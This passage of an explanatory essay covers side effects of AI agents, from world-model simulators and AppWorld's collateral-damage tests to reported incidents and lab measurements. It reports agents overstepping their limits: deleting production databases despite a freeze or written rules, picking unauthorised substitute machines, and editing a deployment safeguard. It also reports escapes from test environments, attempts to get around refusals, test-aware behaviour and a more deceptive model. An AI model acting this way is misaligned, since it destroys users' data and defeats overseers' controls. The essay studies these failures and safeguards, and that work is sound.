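Later in 2026, researchers improved simulations by adding back some features that planners had always had. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The command may produce no output, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. A simulator that only predicts the next line of text can easily miss this, because the effect is invisible when it happens.

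The Trace2Env system extracts rules and examples from recordings of the real software. For each action, a language model proposes a list of changes to an explicit state. A separate program checks and applies the list, leaving the other recorded facts unchanged. The model thus writes something like an add and delete list each time an action happens, so it can take the current state into account. A fact missing from the state counts as unknown, not false.

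The researchers tested the system on 100 household tasks in a text game. An agent first completed each task in the simulation, and they then replayed its actions in the real game:

| Simulator | Success in the simulation | Success of the same actions in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 97% | 3% |
| Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |

In a typical failure, the agent used the command "put", which the game does not support. Nothing should have happened, but the prompted model predicted that the object would move. Its later predictions were consistent with that state, which the game had never reached. Part of the improvement may therefore come from information about the game's commands rather than better reasoning about effects. On science tasks, the replay success rate rose less, from 45% to 60%. When GPT-5.6 Sol only had to predict the next response in other software, its average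 score rose from 69.5 to 75.9 out of 100.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

### From benchmarks to open-ended settings

Benchmarks score predictions against an answer key, which usually comes from a program or a fixed set of rules. If a game has no rule for breaking vases, a model that predicts a broken vase loses points, even if a real vase would have broken. A model can also get a perfect score without detecting that a description omits something important.

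Wu and Liu acknowledge that their benchmarks are "toy" domains, but argue that models which fail there are even less likely to succeed in uncertain real-world settings. That is plausible but not certain, because common sense is more useful in a kitchen than in a world where only stable blocks can be painted. High scores don't guarantee success in real settings either, since those rarely come with a complete list of rules.

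Test questions also show the model which facts to check, such as whether block 7 is clear. An agent at work must find such facts by itself, which was the difficulty Dennett's robots faced. GPT-4o's results after a single action suggest that being given the fact to check can make a large difference. It judged 81% of the true-or-false statements about indirect effects correctly, but never produced a complete list of the relevant facts on its own.

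## Since 2024: AI agents acting on real software

Researchers can test a model by having it predict what an action would change. If an agent operates software, they can instead let it act and check what it changed. AppWorld, which a group at Stony Brook University released in 2024, does this with nine simulated apps for everyday purposes such as messaging, shopping and music. According to Steel's *AppWorld*, it has 750 tasks, and agents operate the apps through 457 functions.

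### Checking for collateral damage

AppWorld compares the apps' database before and after the agent's work to list the records that the agent added, deleted or altered. Each task's tests specify which changes are required and which others are allowed. Any other change counts as collateral damage, and the agent fails the task even if it did everything the user asked.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove every song by one band from a playlist, and the only permitted change is deleting those entries. The agent might instead delete the whole playlist and build a new one without the band. The new playlist contains the right songs, but the comparison shows that the old one is gone, along with any comments on it.

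In AppWorld, a single forbidden change is enough to fail, whereas Klassen and colleagues' planner counts changes. AppWorld detects only changes that show in its database, so it may miss an agent reading someone's private messages, or making a change and reversing it before finishing.

Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge* lists the share of tasks completed and a stricter score, which gives credit for a scenario (a group of related tasks) only if the agent passes every test for all of its tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* uses data from the public leaderboard, where an agent using Qwen3-14B passed 73% of tasks, one using GPT-4.1 passed 62%, and one using GPT-4o passed 47%. Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, a page that collects published results, lists a score of 89.3% from April 2026 on the easier of the two test sets.

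In these scores, an agent gets zero on a task whether it fails to finish or finishes but damages something else. A score of 89.3% therefore shows only that the tests found collateral damage in at most 10.7% of the tasks.

### Deleted databases

An agent can cause an unwanted side effect because it didn't predict the effect or because its goal gives the effect no weight. Incidents with agents suggest a third case, in which the agent makes the unwanted change on purpose, as a step towards finishing its task. Weld and Etzioni's softbot did this when it deleted documents to free up disk space.

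It is often hard to tell which case an incident belongs to. Most of the evidence comes from the users affected, and part of it is the agent's own explanation, which a language model writes afterwards and which may not match what led to the action.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit that builds apps from plain-English instructions. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

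Public accounts don't establish whether the agent predicted the deletion. But the freeze covered every change to the live system, so the agent could have obeyed it without predicting which data a command would destroy. The failure therefore looks more like giving too little weight to an instruction than like failing to predict an effect. The agent did make at least one false prediction, that the data could not be recovered. The Stack points to Replit's documentation, which describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes.

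The PocketOS case is closer to the vase on the box. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it had a problem with login credentials. It then used an access token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, in a single call that took nine seconds.

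Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent as explaining that it deleted the volume to fix the credential problem and guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, the agent chose the deletion as a means to its task and did not foresee the loss of the production data. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the backups were on the same volume and were lost with it. Reports differ on how much data was permanently lost. Techzine writes that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

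In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test database, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The agent may have been right about what its command would do, but it was wrong about the initial state, which Lifschitz's theorem also requires the model to have right.

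Several users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported deletions the same month. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, lists an executive who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, and a developer who lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests that nobody had requested. OpenAI had already described similar behaviour in the model's system card, a report on safety tests published with a release. In one simulation, a user authorised the deletion of three particular virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working copies of code. It chose these machines deliberately as substitutes, so the wrong removals did not result from a mistaken prediction.

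*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents at several companies have also escaped the test environments meant to contain them.

### What the laboratories measure

Incidents don't show how often agents overstep, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. System cards give some rates, but mostly from tests designed to provoke mistakes.

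For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models worked in simulated office software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous, many resources looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but each task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. Some of the results were:

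| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

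The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. It covers when a model should ask but not what a click will do, so failures of prediction probably didn't cause most of those transactions. Sol could recognise a purchase well enough when it had a reason to stop before making one.

OpenAI also had both models redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, or about one in 1,600 and one in 740. In one flagged case, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code from the main branch to go live. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception for the code it had been asked to deploy.

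The method is better at finding effects that the agent predicts but gives no weight to than effects it fails to predict. A language model simulated the software and wrote most of the responses to the agent's commands, although it could also run code in a reconstructed workspace. If neither the agent nor the simulator accounts for the backups on a volume, the simulation may not show that they are gone. The monitor also relies on the agent's written reasoning, which will not include effects the agent overlooked.

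OpenAI attributes the overstepping in coding to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly ruled it out. This habit resembles the STRIPS assumption that whatever an action's lists don't mention stays the same, except that here whatever the instructions don't mention is open to change. Explicit limits help. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. But someone has to think of each limit first, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints.

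Anthropic has tested destructive actions more directly. It selected transcripts of coding sessions because they contained such actions, and had models continue from that point. According to the notes in *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 took destructive actions in at least 40% of the continuations, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so in at most 25%. Because of this selection, neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

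Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect suspicion of a test to make its results look too good.

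Newer models are not always more careful. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and it had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets resistance. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

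### Limiting and checking changes

Permissions work whether or not the agent predicts the effects of its actions. A sandbox, for example, restricts which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. All the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol that Vaughan found happened with full access and no sandbox. This is encouraging, but one cannot work out how much the sandbox reduced the risk without knowing how many people used each setting.

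Whoever issues a permission decides how narrow it is. PocketOS's token was meant for a limited purpose, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent also ignored a written rule against destructive commands, which the software did not enforce. Even an enforced permission usually applies to an action and not to its indirect effects. Allowing an agent to delete a volume also allows it to delete whatever is stored there.

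When an agent asks for approval before each risky step, a person has to predict what the step will do, and may know no more than the agent about what is on the volume. OpenAI's coding tool has a feature called Auto-review that can send these requests to a second model instead. In tests that began just after a refusal, Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time, mostly by repeating much the same command, while Astra never tried to.

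In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them. Lemkin's order to show all changes first was in effect a request for a dry run, but the agent could skip it. If the software required a dry run, skipping it would be harder. Even then, the preview would include only what the tool was written to report. A preview of the Railway deletion might have listed one volume and not mentioned the backups. The world can also change between the preview and the real run.

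Backups help even when every prediction was wrong, provided that they survive, so they should be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Restoring a backup also has side effects. Replit's rollback, for instance, discards everything since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Backups can't unsend an email or reverse a payment.

An AppWorld-style comparison of states could also serve as a safeguard, if the agent works on a copy and its changes go live only after they pass. This would catch effects that nobody predicted, but only within the copy, so it would miss effects on an outside email server. Someone must also write the list of allowed changes, which is harder for a new request than for a benchmark task prepared in advance. In a live system, other people are making changes at the same time, and a plain before-and-after comparison would count their changes as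 the agent's. Impact penalties that use the starting state as a baseline have the same problem.

### Proving what a program leaves alone

Programmers have their own frame problem. A specification that a procedure adds 50 to account a is also true of a procedure that adds 50 to account a and empties account b. Verification languages such as Dafny, in which a checker tries to prove that code meets its specification, deal with this through a "modifies" clause. Here is one for a procedure that deposits an amount n in account a:

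```
modifies a
ensures  a.balance == old(a.balance) + n
```

The first line allows the procedure to change a and no other existing object. The second gives the effect, where "old" refers to the value before the call. The restriction in the first line resembles the STRIPS assumption, but STRIPS did not check that an operator's lists were complete. Dafny's checker rejects the code if any assignment could change any other existing object. If the procedure calls a second one, the second one's modifies clause must fit inside the first's, which prevents a chain of calls from making changes that the first clause does not allow.

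The clause allows changes to any part of a, so a procedure that also changed the account holder's name would pass unless another line ruled this out. It protects b only if a and b are different objects. If they are two names for one account, a deposit in a also changes b.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed from around 2000, builds the second point into its notation. The formula x ↦ 3 means that the memory cell at address x contains 3. The symbol ∗ means "and, in a separate part of memory". A statement {P} C {Q} means that if P holds and command C runs to completion, Q holds afterwards, and that C touches no existing memory except the part P describes. The frame rule then allows a step from the first of these lines to the second:

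```
{ x ↦ 3 }          [x] := 5   { x ↦ 5 }
{ x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 }  [x] := 5   { x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 3 }
```

The command puts 5 in cell x. Since y is in a separate part of memory, it still contains 3. With an ordinary "and" the step would be invalid, because x and y might be the same cell, and then y would contain 5 too. In general, from {P} C {Q} we can conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} for any R, as long as C does not assign to a variable that appears in R. This rule replaces the separate frame axioms that would otherwise be needed for every command and every other cell.

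Such proofs are possible because memory divides into cells that change independently, which McCarthy and Hayes could not assume of a lamp and a box. The proofs also need the program's code, or a trustworthy specification of whatever it calls. An agent that sends a command to a cloud provider usually has neither. Suppose a specification for Railway's delete command had listed the volume and treated the backups as separate. Checking it against Railway's code and storage layout should have exposed the error. An agent's software that accepted the specification without checking it could have "proved" that the backups would survive.
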